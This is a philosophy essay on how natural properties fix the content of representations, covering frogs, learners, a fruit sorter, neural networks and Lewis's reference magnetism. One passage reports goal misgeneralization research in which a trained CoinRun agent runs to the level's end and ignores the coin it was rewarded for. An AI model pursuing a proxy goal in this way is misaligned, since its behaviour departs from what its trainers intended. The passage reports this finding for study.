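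Martínez's recipe improves on a bare requirement of naturalness. Boyd let the aims of a science determine which clusters matter, but a theory of content that relied on scientists' aims would be circular, because aims themselves have content. Martínez replaces those aims with a causal condition, that the clustering must help explain why the mechanism spread. This condition gives us a reason to prefer one set of explanations over another when we judge how natural a property is. It also excludes the combination of peaches and later lemons, because no process keeps them together.

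The recipe works less well for the frog. Peaches belong to one species, so their reproduction is plausibly a single process. But flies of different species don't interbreed, so something broader, such as shared ancestry, must keep their properties together. Flies also share ancestors with all other insects. To get "fly" rather than one species or all insects, we would need a way to decide where one process ends and the next begins. The preference for the smallest cluster doesn't obviously provide this. A wider group has fewer properties in common, so the rule may favour the widest group.

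Shea has a more direct objection. A rainforest frog might lay its eggs in small pools of water, nearly all of which form inside pitcher plants, and find the pools by the look and smell of the plants. The plant keeps the smell, the look and the water together, so the recipe implies that the frog represents pitcher plants. But the eggs need only water, so nothing would go wrong if the frog laid them in a pool somewhere else. As Shea puts it, what matters to an organism is whether its behaviour succeeds, and the property that best explains the incoming information need not be the one that explains success.

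### Shea's convergence condition

Shea's own theory starts with what counts as success for a system, then uses the information carried by the system's signals to fix their content. A *task function* is, in the main cases, an outcome that a system produces across a range of inputs and conditions, and that has become established through natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival. One of the frog's task functions is to catch a fly at a certain place. The signal's content depends on which of its correlations directly explain how the frog achieves this. A represented property must therefore figure in the causal explanation of why the behaviour became established, and must correlate with the signal for a single reason.

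Several candidate contents are easy to rule out. "Small dark thing" does not explain why catching the prey kept frogs alive, and "thing that promotes fitness" merely restates that it did. The pattern of light on the retina may correlate with the signal more closely than flies do, but it helps to explain the catch only indirectly, through its own correlation with a fly. In reply to worries about poison, predators and gravity, Shea observes that causal explanations don't normally mention every relevant detail, let alone every obstacle that didn't arise. This reply is the least secure part of the argument, because it depends on how much detail a good explanation should contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that overly specific contents may still be a problem for Shea, as they are for Millikan.

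The condition about correlation matters most when the history of selection seems to support a disjunction. Suppose that one kind of frog has only ever eaten three species of fly. Catching flies of each species helped to establish the reflex, so the causal history might appear to favour the content *species one, two or three*. The signal also makes that disjunction more probable. But to explain why, we have to explain why the signal makes flies more probable, and then add separately for each of the three species that it is a kind of fly. Shea thinks that, with these additions, the correlation no longer holds for a single reason. "Fly" and "flying nutritious object" both satisfy the two conditions better.

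The original reason may not be about flies. The signal makes flies more probable only because flies are small, dark and always moving, so its connection to flies depends on this further fact about them. Simplicity of correlation alone would favour "small dark moving thing", a property that has already failed the condition about success. Shea needs the two conditions to converge because neither gives the intended answer alone.

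Shea argues briefly that natural properties are better candidates for content than arbitrary disjunctions, because causal explanations determine content and arbitrary disjunctions rarely figure in them. Shea doesn't give a general account of which properties can figure in such explanations, so the argument is open to a version of Franklin-Hall's objection that interventionist accounts of explanation need a restriction on variables but don't supply one. The theory does narrow the relevant explanations to those of how the behaviour in question became established and how it succeeds, but within these it relies on naturalness without explaining it.

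The same reliance appears in Shea's answer to a puzzle about "reduced content" that Christopher Peacocke raised in 1992. An organism's light cone is the region of space and time that a signal travelling no faster than light could connect with the organism. Every fly that ever affected an ancestral frog was within that frog's light cone, so the history of selection fits *fly within the frog's light cone* as well as *fly*. Shea answers that causal explanations do not generally appeal to properties like this one. The reduced property contains an irrelevant condition, like Tooley's example of salt in water near a piece of gold. It is not a disjunction, so a ban on arbitrary disjunctions would not exclude it.

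Shea limits these claims to simple systems. Like law-based theories, they do not exclude arbitrary properties from the content of people's thoughts, since people can combine concepts to think about light cones or arbitrary disjunctions. A frog's reflex has no parts that could combine in this way.

### Ties between natural properties

"Fly" and "flying nutritious object" remain tied. A biologist might use the first to classify the prey and the second to describe its place in the frog's ecology, and both appear in good explanations of the reflex. "Fly" is also ambiguous. It could cover only Diptera or include other flying invertebrates, and it could group them by descent or by shared features. A small dark moth, which is not one of the Diptera, shows the differences. In the table, "fly" covers only Diptera, and we assume the moth is good to eat.

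| Theory | Content of the frog's signal | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at the moth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | Small dark moving thing | Accurate | Accurate |
| Martínez | Fly | Error | Error |
| Papineau | Flying insect | Error | Accurate |
| Millikan | Frog food | Error | Accurate |
| Shea | Fly, or flying nutritious object | Error | Undecided |

Some philosophers look for further constraints. Nicholas Agar proposed in 1993 that the signal represents small, dark, moving frog food, which combines the properties that contributed to selection. Constraints can also come from the interaction between a system's parts. Shea discusses a brain area that helps to judge either the colour or the direction of a display of moving dots, depending on the task. One state might represent that most of the dots are red, or that red predominates by density. Another state registers which task is under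 way, and it might represent that the reward depends on the colour of most dots or on the predominant colour density. The two states explain the choice properly only if their contents match, which rules out the mixed pairs but leaves both matching pairs possible.

The frog's reflex has fewer parts, so there is less to constrain its content. Shea sees no reason to expect such a simple system to distinguish flying insects from flying nutritious objects. We might say that the signal has both contents, or that it has one definite content that our words are too precise to express. Shea doesn't choose between these options, although he thinks the second unlikely for this pair. A naturalness requirement can't decide between the two properties, because both are natural enough to satisfy it.

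Bergman goes further and argues that the contents of such signals are indeterminate. This would be disastrous if anything could be the content, as in Saul Kripke's puzzle about rules, where past uses of a word fit every possible future use. But the candidates for the frog's signal form a limited range, from what the frog can detect to what it can use. Philosophers disagree even about which answer within this range a successful theory should give. Bergman thinks the best explanation of this disagreement is that no single answer is correct. The signal is subject to several norms, each of which is based on a real part of its evolutionary history and gives it a content.

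The disagreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, since philosophers could also disagree because they want to explain different things. Bergman can accept this, and describes the contents as a "mosaic" in the 2024 article. The signal indicates a speck more reliably than it indicates an insect, but the tongue's movement makes more sense if the thing is an insect. Someone interested in how the frog processes information will prefer the speck content, while someone interested in how it feeds itself will prefer the insect content. Correctness then comes in respects and degrees, so a snap at a pellet is right in one respect and wrong in another.

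In its basic form, the theory also lets the mosaic include an image on the retina, which almost nobody accepts as something the signal represents. Bergman leaves open whether to tolerate this content or add a condition to exclude it. Bergman has withdrawn an argument from the 2021 article that compared the frog's signal to vague words like "bald". A list of candidate contents has a sharp boundary, but the range of acceptable meanings of a vague word does not seem to. The 2021 article argued that indeterminacy need not spread to human beliefs, because a belief can arise from many kinds of evidence and contribute to many kinds of action, so no single trigger or response can compete with its ordinary content.

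Frances Egan gives up the search for a relation that fixes content. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she accepts that internal vehicles are real but treats their contents pragmatically. In her more recent Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she states that a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none, and that attributing content is always a pragmatic matter. On her view, the scientific theory proper describes what mathematical function a mechanism computes, how it does so, and which things in the normal environment its states correlate with. The content is a "gloss" that connects the theory to what we wanted to understand. Scientists would call the frog's signal a fly detector or a food detector depending on what they were trying to explain.

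*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk 2025) explains Egan's argument with an example from face recognition. A state in a brain area that responds to faces may correlate with faces, with face-like shapes, and with two dots above a curved line. According to Egan, researchers choose "face" because it makes the point of their work clear. Egan holds that content could belong to the theory proper only if scientists used it to identify the states they study and some natural relation, rather than the researchers' purposes, determined it. Egan argues that neither condition holds. Scientists identify states by the functions they compute, which can stay the same when the content changes, and the ties discussed above suggest that no one relation is privileged.

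Heemskerk accepts both standards and argues that contents meet them in Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition. Content is essential only if changing a state's content changes how well the system recognises faces or how it does so. Heemskerk argues that this condition holds in the study, and that the system's own abilities to discriminate and decode faces limit which contents we can attribute. If this is right, some contents are more than a gloss. But one case doesn't show that every state has a content of this sort, and the proposal is unlikely to settle whether the frog's state represents flies or flying nutritious objects in general, because neither the frog's eye nor its tongue distinguishes flies from other flying nutritious objects.

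None of these responses makes it reasonable to attribute *insect before t or pellet after t* to the frog, but their reasons differ. For Shea and Bergman, the property is unsuitable because of facts about explanation and resemblance that hold whether or not anyone studies frogs. Egan would presumably say that such a gloss would not help anyone understand the frog's behaviour. Egan therefore does not have to require content itself to be natural, but would still need to explain why natural descriptions are so much more useful to us than arbitrary ones.

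## What a learning history can settle

A frog inherits its reflex, so its signal gets its function from its ancestors' history. An animal that learns also has its own history, in which rewards and punishments connect some of its internal states to some kinds of behaviour. A trainer can arrange that history so that properties which usually occur together occur separately. Learning might therefore settle some questions about content that natural selection leaves open.

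### The end of the learning period

Dretske's 1981 book, in a passage quoted in Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), allows for error by tying content to a learning period. During learning, the signals are strong enough to carry the information that something is F, and the learner develops an internal state that is selectively sensitive to this information. Later, weaker signals can also trigger the state, which can then be false.

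The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of Fodor's objections. The first is that no principled line separates learning from having learned. A child uses a word correctly, then wrongly, then correctly again, and may go on adjusting for years. The second is that even a clear end to training would not settle what R represents. Suppose the workers stop correcting the sorter on a Friday, and on Monday a red ball arrives in poor light and turns R on. The same ball would have turned R on if it had arrived on Thursday, during training. So we could equally say that R had learned to represent "tomato or badly lit red ball" rather than "tomato". Appealing to the workers' intention to teach the machine "tomato" would explain R's content by assuming the content of their thoughts.

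Dretske's defenders have a better answer. If the ball had arrived on Thursday, the workers would have corrected the machine, weakening the connection between R and the gate, whereas tomatoes strengthened it. This difference does not require a teacher, since a foul taste corrects a bird in much the same way. But the answer changes the theory, because content now depends on what the training would reinforce rather than on what the state perfectly indicated during training. That is probably an advantage. In the chapter after *Covariance II*, Cummins observes that organisms appear to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it, so there may be no learning periods of the kind Dretske described.

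### A growing list of signs

Dretske's "Misrepresentation" (1986) gives learning a different role. It holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state indicates many things at once, so we need to know which of them it has the function of indicating. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the bacteria swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet can lure them to the surface. If the magnets inside the bacteria have the function of indicating oxygen-free water, they misrepresent where it is. If they only have the function of indicating the direction of the surrounding field, they make no mistake, because the bar magnet has changed that field.

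Dretske saw no principled way to reject the second description, and concluded that such simple organisms have no clear capacity for misrepresentation. He thought that learners do have one. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, and Cummins both reconstruct the argument, which adds complexity in stages:

1. Give the organism a second sensor, for temperature, since deeper water is usually colder. Either sensor can turn on an internal state, D, that makes the organism change direction. D does not indicate a change in the magnetic field, because it may come on when only the temperature has changed. For the same reason, it does not indicate a change in temperature.
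2. D still indicates a disjunction, that the field or the temperature has changed. If that were its content, D would again make no mistake about the bar magnet.
3. Now let the organism learn by association, so that any stimulus that regularly goes with oxygen-free water can come to turn D on. The list of stimuli changes over the organism's life, so no definite disjunction is what D indicates throughout.
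4. D does indicate oxygen-free water throughout. If D has one function that lasts through all this learning, it must be to indicate oxygen-free water.

The argument is attractive because it does not rely on naturalness. On this argument, the disjunction fails because it is unstable, however much its members have in common.

Slater objects that step 3 depends on an ambiguity. Dretske requires a function to be "time-invariant", which could mean that what the state indicates cannot change, or only that it has not changed. Suppose a creature can learn new signs but only ever meets one. On the first reading, its state fails the requirement because what it indicates could have changed, but it is hard to see why this should prevent the state from having the function of indicating that one sign. Dretske lets local regularities determine what things indicate, so a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor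 as long as squirrels don't start regularly pressing the button. On the second reading, the creature's state meets the requirement. On either reading, the ability to learn does not by itself remove the unwanted content.

An animal whose list of signs really has changed avoids this objection, but Slater also asks why a slowly changing state could not acquire a new function in each long interval. We can go further and propose a single, unchanging function of indicating whatever the current signs are. The description "One of the current signs of oxygen-free water is present" is as constant as "there is oxygen-free water that way". If the first description gave D's content, D would be correct whenever any stimulus on the list set it off, and the bar magnet would again cause no error.

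The best reply to this proposal is that a stimulus gets onto the list by accompanying oxygen-free water, so the water explains the list and not the other way around. I think this is a good reason to say that the state represents the water, but it replaces Dretske's argument with one about what explains the learning.

Another weakness is that step 4 assumes learners attach D only to true signs of oxygen-free water. Slater replies that only a "Perfect Learner" would do this, and that real animals develop aversions to harmless foods, attack whatever is nearby after a painful event, and keep avoiding things long after the danger has passed. A weaker notion of indication, on which D only has to make oxygen-free water more probable, would allow for some bad signs but also let in more rival candidates.

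Even a perfect learner might keep some disjunctions. Cummins describes a state that both mice and shrews cause. A cat could learn a dozen signs of mice, by sight, sound and smell, but if shrews shared them all, "mouse or shrew" would remain as constant as "mouse". Learning more signs removes disjunctions of signs, but it separates two kinds of animal only if some sign belongs to only one of them. If the engineers gave the sorter a microphone, for example, it could learn that rubber balls bounce.

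### Recruitment

Dretske's 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*, centers on explanation, and its main distinction is between triggering and structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a thermostat that someone has wired to a garage door. The triggering cause is the rise in temperature, which explains why the door opened this afternoon but not why the thermostat controls the door instead of the furnace. The structuring cause is the reason for the wiring, which might be that the owner found that opening the door cools the house.

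Learning can make an internal state cause behavior without anyone having to wire the two together. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. Some internal state, C, occurs when the light is on, and at first it has no effect on pressing. Because pressing brings food only when the light is on, C gradually comes to cause pressing. According to Dretske, learning recruits C as a cause of pressing because C indicates the light, and so C acquires the function of indicating the light. From then on, C represents the light and can misrepresent whether it is on.

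Lockery and Stich find something close to this in the sea slug *Aplysia*. A touch on its siphon, a fleshy spout, makes the animal withdraw its gill, and a shock to the tail makes it withdraw the gill much more strongly. Experimenters paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons, but not another, with tail shocks. Only the first neuron's effect on the gill grew. Learning strengthened that neuron's existing connection to the motor neuron instead of making a new one, but it still favoured that neuron because its activity had coincided with the shocks.

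Robert Rescorla's experiments with rats, which Slater describes, show that recruitment takes more than perfect indication. Two groups of rats heard a tone that always came with a shock. One group also received shocks without the tone. The tone came to disrupt bar-pressing only in the other group, even though those rats received fewer shocks overall. The tone raised the probability of a shock more for them, because they received no shocks without it.

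The harder question is which of the things C indicates explains its recruitment. *Building Belief* (Stich 1990) describes the rat's box in more detail. When the experimenter closes switch A, the light comes on and switch B closes, which connects the bar to the food dispenser. C then indicates that the light is on, that A is closed, that B is closed, that pressing the bar will produce Rat Chow, and that pressing it will produce food. Stich doubts that we can use the notion of function to choose among these, and points out that Dretske relies on an intuitive grasp of that notion without analysing it.

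We can narrow the list by asking what would have happened if these conditions had not occurred together. Pressing would still have brought food if the bulb had failed while switch B closed, but not if the light had come on while B stayed open. So pressing brought food because B was closed, and the light merely accompanied this. But the rat cannot see the switches, and C became connected to pressing only because it responds to the light. As with the frog, one property explains why the behaviour succeeds and another explains why this state controls it, and Dretske's word "because" covers both explanations.

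Lockery and Stich use the example of monarch butterflies, most of which taste foul, and viceroys, which look like monarchs but are harmless. A bird that has learned to avoid monarchs has a state that noxious monarchs, harmless monarchs and viceroys all set off. Only the noxious ones punished the bird, so Dretske's account seems to imply that the state represents noxious monarchs. By the same reasoning, if pressing the bar brought food on only 60 of every 100 flashes of light, C would represent only the rewarded flashes and would be mistaken about the other 40. That seems wrong, since the rat has learned about the light. If the content instead includes everything that sets the state off, the bird's state represents monarchs or viceroys and is never mistaken. *Indication and Adaptation* (Godfrey-Smith 1992) likewise argues that the 1988 theory's attempt to combine correlation with function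 fails, though in ways that point towards a better theory.

### Varied training

Stich's switches always closed together, so nothing in the rat's experience distinguished them, though a different experimenter could have made them close separately. One of Shea's case studies concerns the rough sense of quantity that people and many other animals use to compare collections. A state that correlates with the number of items in a display usually also correlates with their total surface area, since more items tend to cover more space. Training can break this link by rewarding the animal for choosing the display with more items even when those items cover less area.

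Suppose the left display always has eight dots of 1 cm² each, the right display has four dots, and the animal gets a reward for choosing the left.

| Size of each dot on the right | Total area, left and right | Total length of the dots' edges, left and right | Properties that favour the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 8 cm² and 4 cm² | 28.4 cm and 14.2 cm | Number, area, edge length |
| 3 cm² | 8 cm² and 12 cm² | 28.4 cm and 24.6 cm | Number, edge length |
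| 5 cm² | 8 cm² and 20 cm² | 28.4 cm and 31.7 cm | Number |

An animal trained only on displays like those in the first row might be using any of the three properties. The second row separates number from area but not from edge length, and the third separates it from edge length. If the animal learns to choose correctly across all three rows, number rather than area explains its rewards. On a theory that ties content to the explanation of successful learning, this is a reason to say that the state represents number.

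Each new kind of trial can rule out only the rival properties that the trainer has thought of, or that happen to vary. No trial before 2030 can distinguish number from *number before 2030 or area from 2030 onward*. Varied training therefore mostly helps to distinguish between properties that are already fairly natural.

### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper by Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues, shows what can happen when training is not varied enough. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, normally at the far right. They trained a neural network on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The network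 still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels, the network missed the coin less often.

Later work has looked for training methods that make better use of rare cases. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end in one level out of 10,000. A network that always runs to the end can still collect 99.99% of the available reward, so training that maximises average reward does little to correct it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts, Anwar and colleagues instead use regret, the gap between the reward a network gets on a level and the most it could have got there. This network misses the whole reward on the unusual level, so a method that tries to reduce the largest regret will concentrate on that level.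 They prove that this objective rules out the failure in their setting, while approximately maximising average reward does not. In their experiments, which used simple grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust but did not always find the ideal policy. The remedy also needs some levels in which the two properties do not occur together.

### Whether training confers functions

These results bear on content only if training can give a network's states functions. A single training step in the sorter looks much like Dretske's recruitment. Let *r* be 1 when R is on and 0 when it is off, let *y* be the probability with which the network opens the gate, and let *t* be 1 if the workers want the gate open and 0 if they don't. With a standard way of measuring error, a training step changes the strength of the connection from R to the gate by

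η(*t* − *y*)*r*,

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Take η = 0.1 and *y* = 0.6. A tomato that turns R on strengthens the connection by 0.04, and a ball that turns R on weakens it by 0.06. When R is off, nothing happens to the connection. So R comes to control the gate because it tends to be on when opening the gate is right.

Dretske's account needs an explanation of why the state has its present effects, and the corrections provide one regardless of who benefits. This answers the objection that the cannery gets the benefit, whereas the rat eats the food it earns. The corrections depended on whether the item was a tomato, and we can state that dependence without mentioning what the workers thought.

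Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a similar view of language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that a model's internal states can be about the world if they carry information about it and training has given them the function of doing so. Their main example is fine-tuning on human feedback, in which people favour some answers partly because they are true. Training only on next-word prediction is a less clear case. A state that carries information about where Paris is may help the model predict sentences about Paris, so both the city and the sentences help explain why training kept the state.

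CoinRun raises the same difficulty for an internal state that makes the network run to the right, even if training does confer functions. The reward depended on the coin, since reaching the end without it would have earned nothing. If content depends on why the behaviour succeeded, the better interpretation of the state is therefore "the coin is that way", which is wrong when the coin is elsewhere. If content depends on what the state responds to, the better interpretation is "the end of the level is that way", which is still correct in that case. The training history includes both facts and doesn't settle which of them fixes content.

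### An objective that any feature satisfies

Some training has no corrections at all. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method for finding what a language model knows without telling it any answers. For each yes-or-no question, the researchers give the model one version that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no". They then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to assign each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are *a* and *b*, the probe's error on the question is

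(*a* − (1 − *b*))² + min(*a*, *b*)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. The hope was that few features of sentences would have this structure, and that truth would be one of them.

Farquhar, Varma, Kenton and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions gives the lowest possible error. For example, if the feature is whether a question mentions tomatoes, then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 for questions that mention them, and *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 for the rest. Both error terms are zero in each case. The feature "true if asked before 2030, false if asked later" therefore has the same error as "true".

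The proof does not show what a real probe will find, because a real probe can find only features it can read from the activations. The researchers therefore added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probe often learned which word was present instead of whether the review was positive. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, it often learned Alice's opinion.

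*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito et al., 2024) offers a partial repair. The method groups similar activations and adjusts each group separately, which removes prominent differences, such as the one between "Banana" and "Shed", before the probe can learn them. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that it does not separate what a model knows from the knowledge of a character it is simulating. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues search for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On several standard tasks, models trained on these answers did as well as models trained on correct ones. But the method failed to recover an idiosyncratic preference for poems that mention the sun. It seems to find concepts already prominent in the model, which helps when truth is one of them.

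### Naturalness as a tie-breaker

Naturalness can exclude some of the candidates that training leaves open. It counts against "true before 2030, false later", which no amount of present-day training could rule out. It counts much less against Alice's opinion, which is a reasonable thing to represent and helps to predict what Alice will say. Nor is the coin clearly more or less natural than the end of the level.

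Relying on naturalness could also favor the wrong candidate. Suppose that every tomato in the sorter's training carried a small green sticker and nothing else did, but that R later comes on for lemons with stickers and stays off for tomatoes without them. "Tomato" is a more natural property than "thing with a green sticker", because tomatoes have much more in common. If naturalness decided every tie in the training data, R would therefore represent tomatoes and be wrong about nearly everything the sorter handled afterwards. Someone who wants to explain how the corrections arose might accept this, since the workers were correcting for tomatoes, but the sticker interpretation would better predict what the gate does.

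The training data fit "tomato" and "sticker" equally well, but the trained network responds differently to the two. We should therefore apply a tie-breaker for content only after testing how the state responds when one candidate applies and the other does not. Such tests leave fewer ties, mostly between properties that nobody can yet test separately. In those cases, no evidence contradicts a preference for natural properties, although the network may have a built-in bias toward some ways of continuing the pattern.

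## Naturalness in the interpretation of a whole agent

Using naturalness as a tie-breaker needs some justification, which interpretationism includes in its account of content. Interpretationists ask which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of everything an agent perceives and does, rather than looking for a law or function that fixes what each internal state represents. The agent's states have whatever contents the best overall interpretation assigns to them. If assigning natural contents is part of what makes an interpretation good, then naturalness constrains content directly, whether or not a law connects the represented property to any particular state.

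The approach needs some constraint of this kind, because otherwise far too many interpretations would be equally good.

### Putnam's argument

Around 1980, the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked what connects our words to particular things. Suppose an interpretation of our words only has to make our best theory of the world true. As Lewis restates the argument, this requirement is almost trivial to meet, because any consistent theory is true on countless interpretations, provided the world contains enough things.

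We can see why from a theory with just two sentences, "there are exactly two tomatoes" and "exactly one tomato is ripe". If "tomato" applies only to the Moon and the Eiffel Tower, and "ripe" only to the Moon, both sentences are true, whatever the facts about real tomatoes. For larger theories, logicians can prove that if a theory is consistent, some collection of objects, perhaps numbers, satisfies all of its sentences. If there are enough things in the world, we can pair them with those objects and reinterpret each word so that the theory is true of those things.

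Requiring the right truth conditions for every sentence doesn't determine what the words refer to. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, describes permuted interpretations, which change what the words refer to without changing when any sentence is true. Suppose a tomato, a lemon and a pepper, called One, Two and Three, lie in a circle. A permuted interpretation could make each name refer to the next item round the circle, and make "red" apply to an item if the item before it is red. "One is red" would then be about the lemon, but it would be true in the same circumstances as before, when the tomato is red, because the tomato comes before the lemon.

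Putnam argued that we can't fix reference by adding a statement such as "a word refers to whatever causes us to use it". He called this "just more theory", because the words in the new statement, such as "causes", need an interpretation too. Lewis agrees. But our words plainly do have fairly definite meanings, so he concludes that there must be a constraint on reference that we did not create by stating it.

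### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's puzzle about rules raises a similar problem for a single word. Suppose a student has never added a number greater than 56, and define "quus" as follows:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if neither number is greater than 56, and 5 otherwise.

Both rules give 50 for 20 and 30, and they agree for every other pair of whole numbers from 0 to 56. But 68 plus 57 is 125, while 68 quus 57 is 5. The puzzle is what makes it true that the student has meant plus, and not quus, all along.

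The student can insist that they were adding, but their past uses of "adding" fit quus equally well. How they would answer a new sum seems more promising, but Lewis notes that a student who meets larger numbers might complain that the problems are too hard. Chalmers adds in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality* that a student who means plus but reasons badly could have the same dispositions as one who means quus and reasons well, so that both would answer 5.

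Quus has the same structure as the dated property in the sorter example, with the size of the numbers in place of the date.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis answers both puzzles by saying that more natural properties are more eligible to be what we mean. Many philosophers call this idea reference magnetism. Being a tomato is far more eligible than being either the Moon or the Eiffel Tower. Quus is "worse by a disjunction" than plus, so a student who has done nothing to favour either rule means plus by default. The student could still mean quus. If they decided to compute quus from tomorrow onwards, the plus interpretation would no longer fit.

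The same problem arises for thoughts. In Lewis's simplified model, an interpretation assigns a probability and a value to each way the world might be. It fits a person if they do what has the highest expected value, given their evidence. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, gives the example of Mary, who orders mushroom soup. Perhaps she wants ordinary soup. Or perhaps she wants, and expects, soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking. With invented numbers, the two interpretations might be:

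| What the soup does when nobody is looking | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays soup | Probability 0.99, value 10 | Probability 0.01, value −100 |
| Turns into a kangaroo | Probability 0.01, value −100 | Probability 0.99, value 10 |
| Expected value of ordering | 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 | −1 + 9.9 = 8.9 |

If going without soup has a value of 0, both interpretations explain why Mary orders it. Nothing she sees or does distinguishes them, because the two possibilities look the same to her. Lewis shows that we can always swap probabilities and values in this way between possibilities that agree about a person's evidence and behaviour.

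Lewis therefore adds principles of charity, which favour interpretations that give people beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with their history. These principles include a presumption that people believe emeralds are green rather than grue. For Lewis, content just is what the best interpretation assigns, and naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation best, much as simplicity is part of what makes a generalisation a law. The presumption is therefore not a psychological hypothesis that evidence could overturn.

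### What Lewis held

On the common reading, Lewis proposed that each individual word means whichever property best combines naturalness with fit to the way people use the word. Williams illustrates the appeal of this proposal with the word "mass". Before the twentieth century, physicists' use of the word fitted two quantities equally well, rest mass and relativistic mass, which also includes energy of motion. If we want to say that Newton was talking about rest mass all along, we could appeal to its greater physical importance.

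Schwarz argues that Lewis never held this theory. Lewis held that sentences get their truth conditions from conventions, which depend on what speakers intend and expect of one another. On this view, naturalness cannot change what a word means without speakers knowing. If someone introduced "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration, then on the common reading the word might mean only "member of the Bush administration", because that is a far more natural class. Schwarz also points out that in "Putnam's Paradox", a main source for the common reading, Lewis warns that it would be better to start with people's attitudes and then explain language.

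Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, also denies that the formula is Lewis's theory, but gives naturalness an indirect role. Naturalness affects which beliefs are reasonable, and interpreting people charitably means attributing reasonable beliefs to them. Their beliefs in turn help to determine what their words mean. The relevant kind of naturalness concerns how much evidence someone needs before it is reasonable to believe something. It is not closeness to fundamental physics, as Weatherson's example of green suggests. It is not resemblance either, since everything in a world where all emeralds are green has the property of being in such a world, and sharing that property does not make things alike.

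The two readings differ over an objection that Williams published in 2007. A mathematical model could supply fairly natural referents that make all our sentences true, so the formula might imply that everyday talk is about mathematics. Weatherson replies with an example in which O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge" and Daniels then walks to the fridge. We can explain the walk if Daniels has learned where the beer is, but not if he has learned a fact about a mathematical model. This reply depends on what people do with sentences, and hardly at all on which referents are more natural. Weatherson therefore treats the formula as a useful rule of thumb that fails in extreme cases.

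The textual case against the common reading is strong. Schwarz also thinks Lewis could have dropped objective naturalness without much loss, but this is less clear. Charity already includes principles that have nothing to do with naturalness. For example, people don't normally have a basic desire for a saucer of mud, although mud is no less natural than soup. A list of ordinary human desires and expectations might therefore exclude most bizarre interpretations of people. But we can't assume that a frog or a machine has human desires, so we would have to rely more on a general standard of naturalness to interpret it.

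### The sorter on each reading

We can apply the common reading to the sorter by treating its state R as a word and weighing each candidate's naturalness against its fit with R's use. On the other reading, we have to interpret the sorter as a whole. Schwarz stresses that Lewis assigned contents to whole brain states, so R might not have a separate content. Still, we can treat the camera image as the sorter's evidence and opening the gate as its action, and ask what each candidate would imply about the sorter's beliefs.

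| Candidate content | R as a word | The sorter as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Fits except for the ball in poor light; fairly natural | Reasonable, since a badly lit ball looks like a tomato |
| Red and round | Fits except for the ball in good light; naturalness depends on the measure | Less reasonable, since the sorter would ignore clear evidence of a red, round ball |
| Tomato or red ball in poor light | Fits best, but is less natural | Reasonable as a belief, but odd as something to want |
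| Tomato before 2030 or lemon from 2030 | Fits as well as "tomato" until 2030, but is far less natural | Unreasonable, since past corrections give no reason to keep lemons later |

The common reading excludes the dated property, but choosing between "tomato" and "tomato or red ball in poor light" on that reading depends on how much misfit we should accept for a gain in naturalness, which Lewis didn't specify. The whole-agent reading gives us a reason to reject "red and round" that doesn't depend on ranking it against "tomato".

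Interpreting the whole agent does not clearly exclude the content "tomato or red ball in poor light". Suppose the sorter wants only tomatoes but has this weaker belief about an item. Opening the gate still makes sense because, on the figures used earlier, 90 out of every 98 such items are tomatoes. An agent that could inspect a doubtful item more closely would give us more evidence of what it believes, since only some beliefs would make the extra inspection worthwhile.

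### Natural by whose standard

Lewis's measure of naturalness requires that we could define shoes or string in terms of microphysics. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, doubts that we could, and considers several replacements for the measure.

We could follow Schaffer and count properties from biology or ecology as perfectly natural too. But then it is hard to see why we should exclude psychology, or even the study of meaning. If reference is a perfectly natural relation, we are no longer explaining it in more basic terms.

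Another option is to treat "more natural than" as basic, without measuring it by definitions. The difficulty is that we need to rank whole interpretations, not just single properties. Suppose interpretations A, B and C rank as follows for three words:

| Word | Most natural referent | Second | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | A | B | C |
| Tree | B | C | A |
| Human | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of three words, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Adding numerical scores would break this cycle, but the proposal no longer uses the definition lengths that provided the numbers.

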